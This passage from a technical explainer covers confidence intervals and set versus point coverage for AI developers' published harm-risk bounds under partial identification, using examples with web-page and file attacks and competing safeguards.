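### A hidden assumption about the width

So far the developer has known the untested share exactly. Imbens and Manski also cover the case where it has to estimate the width of the interval, by putting the estimate into the same equation. Stoye (2009), in *More on confidence intervals for partially identified parameters*, found that their proof implicitly relies on the estimate being **superefficient** at zero, an unusual property which means that its error shrinks faster than the usual 1/√N when the true width is at or near zero.

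The reason is that the critical value changes quickly when the width is small. It falls from 1.96 at a width of zero to 1.68 at a width of one standard error. The error in an ordinary estimate of the width is also about one standard error, and collecting more data doesn't shrink it relative to the standard error. The developer therefore can't tell from an ordinary estimate which of the two values to use.

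Stoye shows that missing data have the required property. If evaluation can't reproduce a share Δ of deployment episodes, an estimate of Δ from N sampled episodes has a variance of Δ(1−Δ)/N, which goes to zero as Δ does. With a Δ of 0.1% and 2,000 episodes, the standard error of the estimated share is 0.07 percentage points, compared with 0.31 for the ends of the interval. If Δ is zero, no sample will contain an episode that evaluation can't reproduce, so the estimate will be exactly right. The Imbens-Manski interval is therefore valid for the running example even if the developer has to estimate Δ, provided the developer can sample deployment episodes and record which ones evaluation could reproduce.

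The property usually fails when the lower and upper bounds come from separate evidence, because chance can then put the estimated upper bound below the estimated lower one. In Stoye's repair, the developer calculates the critical values with the width set to zero if the estimated width is below a threshold, and with the estimated width otherwise. Setting the width to zero pushes the critical values towards the two-sided 1.96. The reported region is still built around the original estimates of the two bounds. The threshold must shrink as the sample grows, but more slowly than sampling error does. The repair then keeps coverage at 95% or more in large samples, but makes the region somewhat too wide when the true interval is short. The theory does not specify exactly where to put the threshold.

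Stoye's 2009 interval can also be empty. This happens when the estimated upper bound is so far below the estimated lower bound that no value is compatible with both. Stoye proposed treating an empty interval as a sign that some assumption behind the bounds is false.

### Empty and deceptively short regions

The basic interval from 1.9% to 6.9% cannot be empty, because its upper end is always five points above its lower end. Molinari notes that worst-case bounds of this type, which Manski introduced for missing data, carry no risk of misspecification. A developer introduces that risk by adding assumptions to narrow the interval.

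Some assumptions can never conflict with the data. For example, no test result could contradict the assumption that harm is as common in the untested part as in the tested part, because it concerns episodes that nobody has tested. This assumption gives a 95% region from about 1.4% to 2.6%, but the true risk could still be 6.9%.

Other assumptions can conflict with the data, but they are not necessarily safer, because the developer often would not find out that they are false. Suppose the developer hires testers to provoke harmful behaviour and assumes that they succeed at least as often as harm occurs in ordinary deployment. The testers' harm rate is then an upper bound on the risk, and the lower bound is still 1.9%, from the ordinary sample. Suppose also that each bound has a standard error of 0.3 percentage points, that the errors are independent, and that the developer extends the interval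 by 1.645 standard errors at each end.

| Testers' harm rate | Simple region | Stoye's 2020 region |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0% | 1.4% to 4.5% | 1.4% to 4.5% |
| 2.0% | 1.4% to 2.5% | 1.4% to 2.5% |
| 1.5% | 1.4% to 2.0% | 1.3% to 2.1% |
| 0.8% | Empty | 0.9% to 1.8% |

A low rate may mean that the testers were worse than ordinary users at provoking harm. The assumption is then false, and the worse the testers are, the shorter and lower the simple region becomes. At a rate of 1.5%, the region runs only from 1.4% to 2.0%, because the two bounds nearly contradict each other. A regulator who saw that range would probably mistake it for a precise and reassuring result.

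Researchers construct most confidence regions for partially identified quantities by testing each possible value against the data and keeping the values that the test does not reject. When the assumptions are wrong, the test may reject nearly every value, leaving a small region. In *A Simple, Short, but Never-Empty Confidence Interval for Partially Identified Parameters*, Stoye (2020) calls such results "spuriously precise" and arguably worse than an empty region, which at least alerts the researcher to the problem.

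A formal test of the assumptions offers limited protection. The simplest one rejects them only when the region is empty, so it would not reject them in the 1.5% row. A better test would not help much there either, because the two bounds are in the wrong order by 0.4 points, about one standard error of their difference, and chance could easily explain that. Andrews and Kwon (2024), in *Misspecified Moment Inequality Models*, find that specification tests have relatively low power against a range of wrong models, so passing such a test is only weak evidence that a developer's assumptions are true.

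Stoye's 2020 interval guarantees a minimum width. For independent errors, the recipe has three steps:

- Add 1.645 standard errors to each of the two estimated bounds, as before.
- Take a weighted average of the two bounds, with more weight on the more precise one, and add 1.96 of the average's own standard errors on either side.
- Report everything that lies in at least one of the two resulting intervals.

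The first interval covers too little when the true bounds are close together, and the second when they are far apart. Stoye, who found the rule by simulation, proves that together they reach 95% in every case where the bounds are in the right order. In further simulations, 1.645 still works when the errors of the two bounds are correlated, up to a correlation of about 0.8. Above that, the value needed rises towards 1.96. A researcher who wants to cover the whole set can use 1.96 throughout.

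Behavioural experiments by de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth motivated the method. They used separate groups of participants for the lower and upper bounds, and in one experiment the estimated lower bound, 0.343, was higher than the estimated upper bound, 0.331. Stoye's interval for that experiment runs from 0.318 to 0.356. In the nine results he reports, the margins around the estimates are 3% to 18% smaller than those of a standard method that tests each value, so protecting against empty regions did not make the intervals wider.

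The last row of the table, though, shows a problem for safety claims: Stoye's region ends at 1.8%, below the 1.9% that the ordinary sample supports as a minimum. When the assumptions are wrong, his interval covers a "pseudotrue" value, a compromise between two bounds that cannot both be right. Stoye acknowledges that the practical meaning of this value may be unclear, and it is not the system's risk. If the testers' rate is well below the lower bound, the sensible response is to drop the assumption about the testers and return to the wide interval, with its upper end near 7.4%.

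The basic interval requires none of these methods. Stoye notes that the older Imbens-Manski interval remains valid, and is never empty, for most missing-data bounds, and he urges researchers to check whether this applies to their bounds before they look at any data. In practice, this means checking whether the way the bounds are calculated prevents the upper bound from falling below the lower one.

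### Many unknown quantities

A deployment model for a real product may have separate harm rates for many groups of users and kinds of task. The definitions of set and point coverage stay the same, but choosing the critical value is harder. A point in a many-sided set can lie near several boundaries at once, and the right critical value depends on its distance from each one in standard errors. As with the width of a short interval, the data cannot determine these distances, even in large samples. Methods with uniform coverage have to allow for this uncertainty, usually by using a somewhat larger region.

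Developers would normally care about the overall risk, not about every rate in the model. They could build a region for all the rates together and read off the range of risks it contains, which is valid but gives a wider range than necessary. Molinari gives the example of ten quantities that the data do identify, with independent errors. An ordinary 95% interval for one of them extends 1.96 standard errors on each side, while an interval read off a joint region for all ten extends 4.28. With the standard error from the running example, the margin would rise from 0.6 points to 1.3.

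A less wasteful method tests each possible level of risk directly. For each level *r*, the researcher finds the best-fitting deployment model with that risk and keeps *r* if the fit is good enough. *Testing Inequalities Linear in Nuisance Parameters* (2025) treats the case where the restrictions are linear in the remaining unknowns, and shows that checking whether any model fits is a problem of the same form. When the restrictions are not linear, computation is often the main obstacle. According to Molinari, even eight or ten unknowns can make the search extremely demanding.

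Wrong assumptions can also produce deceptively small regions in many dimensions. *Information Based Inference in Models with Set-Valued Predictions and Misspecification* (2024) constructs a region that is never empty and whose margin for sampling error does not shrink as the assumptions get worse. However, the region is centred on a set of best-fitting values, which need not include the true one.

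## Why can a worst-case decision fail when the region covers only single points?

A region with point coverage may leave out different members of the identified set in different evaluations. This is fine for a researcher who only wants to cover the one true value, but it can mislead someone who chooses between actions by their worst case, because the missing member may be the one under which the chosen action does badly. Henry and Onatski made this point in a note in *Economics Letters*, when econometricians generally preferred point coverage because it can give smaller regions.

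### Choosing by the worst case

Henry and Onatski's decision maker picks one action from a finite list. U(a, θ) is the expected benefit of action *a* if θ is the true description of the world. The decision maker never observes ε, so they have to use the identified set Θ_I.

The **maxmin rule** values each action by its lowest expected benefit over the identified set, and picks the action for which this value is highest:

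choose *a* to maximise min over θ in Θ_I of U(a, θ).

For harm, this means picking the configuration with the smallest worst-case risk. The **minimax-regret rule** compares each action with the best one available under the same θ:

regret(a, θ) = max over a′ of U(a′, θ) − U(a, θ).

The minimax-regret rule picks the action whose largest regret over Θ_I is smallest. It can disagree with the rule that minimizes worst-case loss, because an action that does badly only where every action does badly has little regret. Henry and Onatski's argument applies to both rules.

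With a finite sample, nobody knows Θ_I exactly, so the decision maker substitutes a confidence region C and acts as if C contained every possibility. In *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019), Manski calls this an as-if decision with a set estimate and describes it as an obvious step that researchers have rarely taken.

If C has set coverage, the substitution is safe. Let â be the action that the decision maker chooses on the basis of C. Then

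P( min over Θ_I of U(â, θ) ≥ min over C of U(â, θ) ) ≥ 1 − α.

The proof relies on C containing all of Θ_I in at least 1−α of samples. The minimum over a set is never higher than the minimum over a part of it, so in these samples the value calculated from C is no higher than the true worst case. This holds for every action at once, including one that the decision maker picks after seeing the data. In terms of harm, the largest risk over C is a valid bound on the worst-case risk of whichever configuration the developer releases. The proof uses no special property of U, so it also covers regret.

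### A planner who loses one model

Henry and Onatski use an example they admit is contrived to show what can happen under point coverage. A social planner can offer education to women only, to men only or to everyone. Half the population is male and half is talented, but the planner doesn't know how talent and gender are related. Two models remain possible. In one, all the talented people are men (θ₁), and in the other, all of them are women (θ₂).

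Educating a talented person yields a benefit of B, while educating an untalented person wastes resources and yields −B. Not educating a talented person wastes talent and also yields −B, and not educating an untalented person yields 0. If half the population are men, who are all talented, and half are women, who are all untalented, then educating only women yields −B for both halves, an average of −B. Educating only men yields B for the men and 0 for the women, an average of B/2. Educating everyone yields B for the men and −B for the women, an average of 0.

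| Offer goes to | Talented people are all men (θ₁) | Talented people are all women (θ₂) | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women only | −B | B/2 | −B |
| Men only | B/2 | −B | −B |
| Everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A maxmin planner who knows the identified set educates everyone. A minimax-regret planner does the same, because the largest regret is B/2 for educating everyone and 3B/2 for either of the other offers.

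Now suppose the planner uses a region with point coverage, and in this sample the region omits θ₁ and contains only θ₂. Educating only women then seems to guarantee B/2, so the planner chooses it, even though its true worst case is −B. If the region omits θ₂ instead, the planner makes the corresponding mistake and educates only men.

Point coverage allows the region to lose each model with probability α. The probability that it loses at least one is

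P(θ₁ lost) + P(θ₂ lost) − P(both lost) = 2α − P(both lost).

If the region always misses both models in the same samples, the probability of missing at least one is α, and the region has set coverage. If it never misses both in the same sample, that probability is 2α. Henry and Onatski assume a region that is more informative than one with set coverage, which puts the probability above α. At the 95% level, the planner's guarantee could then fail in up to 10% of samples.

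### Two filters and a hedge

A developer can face the same choice. In the running example, evaluation cannot reproduce 5% of deployment episodes. Suppose an attacker plants hostile instructions for the system in every one of these episodes, and each attack causes harm unless a safeguard stops it. The developer knows that all the attackers use the same channel, either web pages or uploaded files, but not which one. It can deploy only one of three safeguards. A web filter stops every attack through web pages but none through files, and a file filter does the reverse. A general filter stops two thirds of the attacks through either channel. None of the safeguards affects the tested 95% of episodes, of which 2% are harmful, so these contribute 1.9 percentage points of risk in every case.

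| Safeguard | Risk if attacks come through web pages | Risk if attacks come through files | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web filter | 1.9% | 6.9% | 6.9% |
| File filter | 6.9% | 1.9% | 6.9% |
| General filter | 3.6% | 3.6% | 3.6% |

These are Henry and Onatski's payoffs with the sign reversed, scaled so that B is 3.3 percentage points. If the region contains both models, the developer installs the general filter and correctly reports a bound of 3.6%. If the region omits the model with attacks through files, the developer installs the web filter and reports a bound of 1.9%, although the worst case over the identified set is 6.9%. Nothing in that report would make a regulator suspicious, because its bound is lower than the correct report's.

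With more channels, the failure rate can be much higher. Suppose there are ten possible channels, and the developer can either install the general filter or protect nine channels completely and leave one open. Whenever the region omits a model, leaving that model's channel open looks perfectly safe. A region that omits each of the ten models in 5% of evaluations, and never two at once, has 95% point coverage, but the developer's worst-case claim would be false in half of all evaluations.

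These failures may not matter if the claim concerns only the true deployment model. If the attackers actually use files, a region that omits the web-page model leads the developer to the file filter, which happens to be the right one. Andrews and Chen therefore hold that point coverage is enough for a certificate about the actual risk.

### Models that predict the same data

The example doesn't explain how the planner's region comes to exclude one model and include the other. Both models predict the same data, a population that is half male and half female. In the developer's version, both predict that 2% of tested episodes are harmful, and neither predicts anything else that an evaluation could check, so no test result can be evidence for one model over the other.

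The developer can still construct a region that separates them. They could drop the file model whenever the sampled harm rate falls in the lowest 5% of what both models predict (below about 1.5%), and drop the web-page model whenever it falls in the highest 5% (above about 2.5%). This region covers each model 95% of the time and both together 90% of the time, as Henry and Onatski's argument requires. But nobody would have a reason to use it, because an unusually low harm rate is equally unlikely under both models.

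A more natural method starts with the evaluation data. Write T(θ) for the distribution of test results that deployment model θ predicts, and P_X for the true distribution. The developer first computes a region D for the true distribution, with P(P_X ∈ D) ≥ 1−α, and then keeps every deployment model whose prediction lies in D:

C = { θ : T(θ) ∈ D }.

By definition, every member of the identified set predicts the true distribution, so T(θ) = P_X for all of them. If D contains P_X, then C contains the whole identified set. If D misses P_X, then C contains none of it. For any θ in Θ_I, therefore,

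P(θ ∈ C) = P(P_X ∈ D) = P(Θ_I ⊆ C).

Point coverage and set coverage are the same for such a region. In the formula for two models, the probability of losing both equals the probability of losing either, so the failure rate drops back to α or less. The same is true in the ten-channel example.

Econometricians also use this construction, usually called projection. In *Projection Inference for Set-Identified SVARs*, Gafarov, Meier and Montiel Olea (2025) apply it to models of how shocks spread through an economy. They compute a confidence region for the quantities that the data identify, then keep every economic explanation compatible with it. They assume only that this first region is valid, and they obtain coverage of the whole identified set without requiring its bounds to vary smoothly.

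Tamano (2026), in *First-Crossing Reduction and Inference for No-Rescue Effects under Deterministic Rescue*, studies clinical trials in which patients receive additional medication once their condition passes a threshold. Nobody observes how those patients would have fared without it, much as a developer doesn't observe the episodes it cannot reproduce. Tamano proves that the coverage of the region for the observed quantities carries over to the whole identified set at the same level, and that it remains exact in small samples if the original coverage was. The result also holds for groups in which no sampled patient passed the threshold, because the region still allows for the possibility that such patients exist.

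Likelihood methods have the same property. They keep every model that gives the observed data a high enough likelihood, and models that make identical predictions have identical likelihoods. In *Monte Carlo Confidence Sets for Identified Sets*, 95% regions of this type contained the entire identified set in 94.7% to 95.8% of simulated samples from a survey with missing answers.

Henry and Onatski's argument is correct, but the failure in their example occurs only if the region treats compatible models differently. A developer who uses complete deployment models and one of these standard methods will not have such a region.

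### Where the two ends come apart

Intervals for a single number treat compatible models differently, for a good reason. More than one deployment model can produce a risk of 6.9%. The tested harm rate could be 2% with all the untested episodes harmful, or 4% with 62% of them harmful. It cannot be below 2%, because the untested episodes add at most five percentage points to the risk. A low rate in the sample is therefore evidence against a risk of 6.9%, while a high one is not. A risk of 1.9% requires a tested rate of 2% or less, so a high rate in the sample is evidence against it and a low one is not.

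The Imbens-Manski interval relies on this, so it misses one end or the other of the identified interval in 10% of samples. These misses matter to a developer whose decision depends on both ends. An immediate release does the most damage if the risk is high, while a delay is most wasteful if the system was safe all along. A developer that compares the two options over an Imbens-Manski interval is in the same position as Henry and Onatski's planner.

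The consequences are usually much milder than in the planner's case, where there were only two models and losing one changed the worst case from −B to B/2. An interval that misses an endpoint misses it by a small distance. In the running example, when the upper limit falls short of 6.9%, it does so by about 0.13 percentage points on average. If the loss from each option changes gradually with the risk, the developer's guarantee is only slightly wrong. The error is large only if the loss jumps between neighbouring values or the possibilities are far apart, such as attacks through web pages and attacks through files.

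### What projection costs in width

When a developer wants to bound only one number, projection can give a looser bound than necessary. The excess is small in the running example, where the tests measure only one rate. A two-sided 95% region for the tested harm rate runs from 1.37% to 2.63%. Combining each of these rates with every possible harm rate in the untested part gives the earlier set region, 1.3% to 7.5%. If only the upper end matters, the developer can use a one-sided bound of 2.53% for the tested rate, which lowers the projected bound on the risk to 7.4%, the same as the upper end of the Imbens-Manski interval.

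A region for the identified set can be larger than necessary, and the excess grows with the number of quantities the developer has to estimate. According to *Estimating Economic Models with Testable Assumptions* (2020), such a region is not too large if the researcher wants the complete model, but it is too large if the researcher wants only part of the model. This is because D has to allow for errors in every direction, including directions that hardly affect the number of interest.

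The survey with missing answers in *Monte Carlo Confidence Sets for Identified Sets* has two observable frequencies. Projected intervals with a nominal level of 90% covered the identified interval about 97% of the time. This is roughly as expected, because a joint 90% region for two normal estimates extends 2.15 standard errors in each direction, and a single estimate stays within that distance 96.8% of the time. In an application to US airlines with 17 unknowns, projection gave intervals that were much too wide. One unknown was an equilibrium selection probability. It applies to markets of a given type where either of two groups of airlines could operate profitably, but not both, and it is the chance that the first group enters and the second stays out. Its projected interval ran from 0 to 1, so it contained no information, while two methods designed for single numbers gave 0.49 to 0.92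 and 0.61 to 0.84.

Those two methods test each value of the chosen number directly instead of projecting, but they aim to cover its whole identified interval. In the survey simulations, their intervals were on average almost as short as intervals that cover only single values. Most of the extra width therefore came from projection, and very little came from covering the whole interval.

Gafarov and colleagues keep the projection but shrink the region D. They draw many plausible values of the observable quantities from a Bayesian posterior, compute the bounds that each draw implies, and shrink D until the projected interval contains the bounds for exactly 95% of the draws. In their study of the US labour market, the original intervals allowed for an expansion of labour supply either raising or lowering wages, while the adjusted intervals implied lower wages in every quarter for five years.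 The 95% is a Bayesian probability that holds for any prior on what the data cannot identify. A version with exact coverage over repeated samples requires simulations across a grid of all possible values of the observable quantities, and several applications have too many values to cover.

A region shrunk this way is reliable only for the numbers used to shrink it. If the developer adjusts it to the risk with the web filter and then uses it to bound the risk with the file filter, that bound may hold less than 95% of the time. To choose between the three filters, the developer would have to adjust the region to all three risks together, which the method of Gafarov and colleagues allows. The region will then be somewhat larger than one adjusted to a single filter.

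## When does a developer's risk certificate need set coverage?

Whether a developer's risk certificate needs set coverage depends on what the developer claims and when it chooses a configuration. Henry and Onatski's planner made a worst-case claim about an action chosen from the data, and point coverage was too weak to support it. Many developers don't need as strong a guarantee.

### From a region to a certificate

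Let â be the configuration that a developer picks and r̂ the bound it publishes, both worked out from the evaluation data. Andrews and Chen call this pair a certified decision if

P( R(â, θ) ≤ r̂ ) ≥ 1 − α

for every deployment model θ and every distribution of test results that can occur together under the developer's assumptions.

Their first proposition turns a confidence region into a certificate. Take a region C with point coverage, and let the bound be the largest risk of the chosen configuration over that region:

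r̂ = max over θ in C of R(â, θ).

This bound is a valid certificate for any â. Let θ be the true deployment model. Whenever C contains θ, the true risk R(â, θ) is one of the values in the maximum, so it is at most r̂. C contains θ in at least 1−α of samples, so the bound holds at least that often. The proof works however the developer picks â, so the choice may depend on the data. A developer who picks the configuration with the smallest r̂ gets the lowest bound that C can support.

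Andrews and Chen also show that a developer can start from a confidence region without getting a worse bound. For any certified decision â with risk bound r̂, the set of all θ with R(â, θ) ≤ r̂ contains the true θ with probability at least 1−α, by the definition of a certificate. This set is therefore a confidence region with point coverage. Picking the best configuration for it gives a bound at least as low as r̂, up to an arbitrarily small tolerance.

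They remark that, under partial identification, coverage of θ in Imbens and Manski's sense is enough as long as θ itself, and not the identified set, matters for the decision. According to a footnote, if the loss from an action is instead its largest loss over the identified set, certificates require regions that cover that set. Henry and Onatski use a loss of this kind, as do Christensen, Moon and Schorfheide (2022) in *Optimal Decision Rules when Payoffs are Partially Identified*, who derive rules that minimise the maximum risk or regret over the identified set. Set coverage is stricter than necessary for a single configuration that the developer fixed beforehand.

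### Four cases

The table separates the two kinds of claim and the two times when a developer can choose a configuration. "Chosen on the same data" means the developer uses the evaluation results to pick a configuration and then computes the bound from the same results.

| Claim | Configuration fixed beforehand | Configuration chosen on the same data |
|---|---|---|
| Actual risk | Point coverage suffices | Point coverage suffices |
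| Worst case | Point coverage suffices | Point coverage can fail, set coverage suffices |

**Actual risk.** Andrews and Chen's proposition proves both entries in this row, but it requires a region for the complete deployment model, which includes the harm rate of every configuration the developer might pick. A separate 95% interval for each configuration is not enough. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026) gives the textbook case of a researcher who estimates several candidates and reports the one with the highest estimate. A candidate is most likely to be selected when its estimate happens to be too high, so its ordinary interval misses the true value more often than it should. Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, note that this problem, known as the winner's curse, affects machine-learning practitioners who report the performance of whichever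 model did best in their tests.

Suppose ten configurations have the same true harm rate, and the developer tests each on its own sample and computes a 95% upper bound for each. The lowest of the ten bounds falls below the true rate in 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, of evaluations. The data in this example are complete, so the failure is unrelated to the identified set. The developer needs one region that covers all ten rates together.

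**Worst case, configuration fixed beforehand.** Let θ_a be the member of the identified set under which configuration *a* does the most harm. It depends on *a* and on what unlimited testing would show, and neither of these varies from sample to sample. Point coverage therefore applies to θ_a as it does to any other member. Whenever C contains θ_a,

r̂ ≥ R(a, θ_a) = max over θ in Θ_I of R(a, θ),

so the bound holds for the worst case with probability at least 1−α. (If no member attains the maximum, the same argument works for members that come arbitrarily close to it.) In the running example, θ_a is the model in which 2% of tested episodes and all untested episodes are harmful. A developer with only one configuration can publish the upper end of the point region, 7.4%, as a 95% bound on the worst case.

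**Worst case, configuration chosen on the same data.** The worst model for the chosen configuration now varies with the sample because the choice does. Point coverage gives no guarantee for a member of the identified set that depends on the data. The region may even be most likely to omit θ_a, the worst model for configuration *a*, in the samples that lead the developer to choose *a*, because omitting it makes *a* look safe. Set coverage solves this because a region that contains the whole identified set contains the worst model for every configuration.

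The same difficulty arises when several worst-case bounds must hold together, even if the developer makes no choice. If a developer publishes bounds for K fixed configurations, and each bound is valid in 95% of evaluations, the developer can be sure only that all K are valid together in at least 100% − K × 5% of evaluations.

A developer often doesn't need set coverage, even when it uses the data to choose a configuration. If one deployment model is the worst for every configuration on the menu, a region with point coverage contains that model in at least 95% of samples, and whenever it does, all the worst-case bounds hold at once. Suppose the developer compares several versions of a system and has no information about how any of them behaves in the untested 5% of deployment. The worst model for every version is then the one in which every untested episode is harmful whichever version the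 developer releases, so a region with point coverage for the complete model is enough. Point coverage can be insufficient only when conditions that are bad for one configuration are good for another, as with safeguards that protect against different attacks.

### Two safeguards and one sampling error

Suppose a developer knows from its logs that 8.8% of deployment episodes contain an attack, which causes harm unless a safeguard stops it. Each attack comes through either a web page or an uploaded file. Safeguard A stops every web page attack, safeguard B stops every file attack, and the developer can install only one. If θ is the share of episodes with a file attack, A leaves a risk of θ and B leaves a risk of 8.8% − θ.

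The developer can trace the channel of some attacks but not others. Traceable attacks make up 3.8% of episodes, and in truth half of them come through files. Untraceable attacks make up another 5% of episodes. So θ lies between 1.9% and 6.9%, and so does 8.8% − θ. Both safeguards have a worst case of 6.9%, but A's occurs when all the untraceable attacks come through files, and B's occurs when they all come through web pages.

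To estimate the split, the developer traces a random sample of 400 attacks. Too many file attacks in the sample would raise both estimated ends of the interval for θ by the same amount, so the ends share one sampling error, *e*. Its standard error *s* is 3.8% × 0.5/√400, or 0.095 percentage points. If the developer adds a margin of *c* standard errors at each end, the region for θ runs from 1.9% + *e* − *cs* to 6.9% + *e* + *cs*. This gives the two upper bounds

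A: 6.9% + e + cs

B: 8.8% − (1.9% + e − cs) = 6.9% − e + cs.

The developer installs the safeguard with the lower bound, which is A if *e* is negative and B if *e* is positive. In both cases the published bound is

6.9% − |e| + cs.

The worst case is 6.9% whichever safeguard the developer installs, so the bound is too low whenever |*e*| exceeds *cs*. This happens in 10% of evaluations with a margin of 1.645 standard errors and in 5% with a margin of 1.96.

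The actual-risk claim fails less often. Suppose all the untraceable attacks come through files, so that A leaves a risk of 6.9% and B leaves 1.9%. If *e* is below −1.645*s*, the developer installs A and publishes a bound that is too low. If *e* is above 1.645*s*, it installs B and again publishes a bound below 6.9%, but the actual risk is 1.9%, so the claim is true. The claim therefore fails only when *e* is below −1.645*s*, which happens in 5% of evaluations. For every other value of θ, the failure rate is the same or lower.

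| Margin in standard errors | Worst-case claim, A fixed beforehand | Worst-case claim, lower bound chosen | Actual-risk claim, lower bound chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.645 | Fails in 5% | Fails in 10% | Fails in at most 5% |
| 1.96 | Fails in 2.5% | Fails in 5% | Fails in at most 2.5% |

For instance, if 180 of the 400 traced attacks came through files, the developer would install A and publish 6.87%. With the smaller margin, bounds that are too low fall short by about 0.04 percentage points on average. This does little practical harm here, but the developer would be wrong to call the bound a 95% guarantee.

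The shortfall in coverage can be much larger in real applications. *Post-Selection Inference for Partially Identified Parameters* (Han and McCloskey, 2024) studies eight policies that combine a high-school diploma with later job training. The data only narrow each policy's effect to an interval, and a policymaker picks the policy with the best estimated worst case. In simulations based on this setting, ordinary 95% intervals for the chosen policy had coverage of 66% under one data-generating process and 88% under another. Coverage fell short partly because the policy was chosen for its estimate, and partly because each estimated bound is itself the largest or smallest of several noisy numbers, which would distort an ordinary interval even for a policy fixed beforehand.

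### Picking the model after seeing the data

Set coverage has an equivalent definition in terms of choice. Suppose someone looks at the evaluation data and then names a deployment model θ̂ from the identified set. A region contains the named model with probability at least 1−α, however the person chooses, exactly when it has set coverage:

P(θ̂ ∈ C) ≥ 1 − α for every way of choosing θ̂ from Θ_I ⇔ P(Θ_I ⊆ C) ≥ 1 − α.

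A region that contains the whole identified set contains whatever model the person names, which proves one direction. For the other direction, suppose an adversary knows the identified set and names a member missing from C whenever there is one. Then C contains the named model only if it contains the whole identified set. So if C contains the adversary's choice in 95% of samples, it contains the whole identified set in 95% of samples.

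Kuchibhotla, Brown and colleagues (2018), in *Valid Post-selection Inference in Assumption-lean Linear Regression*, use this proof for a different problem, in which a researcher tries many regressions and reports one. They show that the reported interval is valid for every possible way of choosing the regression if and only if the intervals for all the regressions hold at once. They remark that the proof doesn't use regression, so it carries over to deployment models.

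Set coverage protects against an adversary who names a model after the data come in, whereas point coverage only protects against one who names it beforehand. For example, the earlier region that always leaves out one of 20 compatible models has 95% point coverage, but an adversary who chooses afterwards can defeat it in every evaluation by naming the omitted model.

In the example with two safeguards, the developer unintentionally acts as the adversary by choosing the safeguard with the lower bound. This selects A in the samples that understate A's worst case and B in the samples that understate B's.

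### Many customers

A system on the market usually has more than one deployment model. A bank and a hospital, for example, may use it for different tasks and attract different attackers, so each has its own θ. Suppose that every customer's conditions are compatible with the evaluation results, and that all customers use one configuration, fixed beforehand, with one published upper bound. Every customer's risk is then at most the worst case over the identified set. Since the bound is at least as high as that worst case in 95% of evaluations, it holds for all customers at once in at least 95% of them, and point coverage is enough however many customers there are.

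Even actual-risk claims about fixed configurations need set coverage if customers use different configurations and the claims must all hold together, because more than one deployment model is then true. Suppose the bank installs safeguard A and all its untraceable attacks come through files, while the hospital installs B and all its untraceable attacks come through web pages. Both have an actual risk of 6.9%. With a margin of 1.645 standard errors, the bank's bound is too low in 5% of evaluations and the hospital's in a different 5%, so at least one customer has a false bound in 10% of evaluations.

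Andrews and Chen recommend confidence sets partly because decision-makers the analyst has never met can use them to derive their own certificates. With point coverage, each of these users gets an individual 95% guarantee. A developer needs set coverage if it wants to tell a regulator that all its customers' bounds are correct, or if a lawyer might later search the customer list for a bound that failed.

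No type of coverage helps a customer whose conditions lie outside the identified set. If evaluation could reproduce only 80% of one customer's episodes and 2% of those were harmful, that customer's worst case would be 21.6%, and a bound of 7.4% would be irrelevant to it. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which studies certificates for AI agents that attempt multi-step tasks, cautions that such bounds depend on modelling and transport assumptions that audits do not test. (A transport assumption is one that lets results from one setting apply to another.)

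Assuming the worst possible conditions may also be too pessimistic. Andrews and Chen show how to limit the conditions considered in an analysis of a Seattle programme that recommended neighbourhoods to low-income families with housing vouchers. The programme's designers had noisy estimates of how well children from each neighbourhood do later in life, but they could not have learned from any data where families would move. Andrews and Chen take the top third of neighbourhoods by these estimates and compute a lower bound on the average gain under the least favourable permitted pattern of moves. To allow for sampling error, they use the 95th percentile of the largest error over every possible list of neighbourhoods and every permitted pattern. The bound is therefore valid even though the list comes from the same data.

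How large a gain Andrews and Chen can certify depends on which patterns of moves they permit. If families spread evenly over the recommended neighbourhoods, the gain in King County is at least 4.0 percentile ranks of adult income. If families may concentrate in the worst of them, Andrews and Chen can certify a gain only when the moves cover at least 45% of the recommended neighbourhoods. This assumes that the families' original neighbourhoods match those of voucher holders in general. Families in the actual experiment moved to 46 of 132 neighbourhoods, about 35%, where the bound is slightly below zero. An AI developer could make a similar calculation by assuming, for example, that no more than half of the untested episodes involve the same type of attack. The developer would need evidence for that assumption, but it is easier to argue about than a demand for safety under all conditions.

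### Attackers who read the evaluation

If an attacker reads the published results before deciding how to attack, the true deployment model depends on the data, and an actual-risk claim is only as safe as a worst-case claim. In the example with two safeguards, an attacker who sees that the developer has installed A will use files, and one who sees B will use web pages. The actual risk is 6.9% in both cases, so the developer's bound, with a margin of 1.645 standard errors, fails in 10% of evaluations.

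Point coverage is still enough for a developer with one fixed configuration and a single upper bound. The attacker can choose any model in the identified set but cannot do more harm than the worst one, and the evaluation does not change which model that is.

This protection assumes that the attacker stays inside the identified set. An attacker could instead attack more than 8.8% of episodes, or find a method that works in conditions where the system passed its tests. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) argues that a more demanding statistical test cannot constrain an intervention that begins after observation ends. Moving from 1.645 to 1.96 therefore doesn't protect against such an attacker, and the developer has to keep monitoring the system or restrict what outsiders can do to it.

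### Ways to protect the choice

A developer who chooses between configurations based on test results can use a region with set coverage, re-evaluate the chosen configuration on fresh data, or correct for the number of configurations considered.

Set coverage is the most general protection. It requires no record of how the developer made its choice, and it remains valid if staff looked at the results informally, changed their minds or applied several criteria. *Valid post-selection inference* (2013) uses the term "simultaneity insurance" for the same idea in regression. However, the developer must specify the menu of configurations before looking at the data, which would rule out a new safeguard that someone designs after reading the transcripts of failed tests. Kuchibhotla and colleagues impose the same limit on the researcher's menu of variables.

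In the two-safeguard example, set coverage raises the margin from 1.645 to 1.96 standard errors, an increase of 0.03 percentage points. The developer could offset this by tracing 42% more attacks. The increase is larger when many rates are estimated separately.

The developer can use one set of tests to choose a configuration and an independent set to compute the bound. The configuration is then fixed before the second set is used, so point coverage is enough for both kinds of claim. This works however the developer makes the choice, even if they design new safeguards in response to the first set.

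The burden of a fresh evaluation depends on how much the developer learns from each test run. Suppose a developer can do 20,000 runs, has ten configurations with harm rates near 2%, and learns about only one configuration from each run. It could divide the runs equally among the ten and correct for having chosen one of them, or it could use 10,000 runs to choose a configuration and the other 10,000 to evaluate it.

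| Plan | Runs behind the published bound | Margin for the tested part |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 runs each, no correction (invalid) | 2,000 | 0.51 points |
| 2,000 runs each, correction for ten | 2,000 | 0.81 points |
| 1,000 runs each, then 10,000 fresh runs on the chosen one | 10,000 | 0.23 points |

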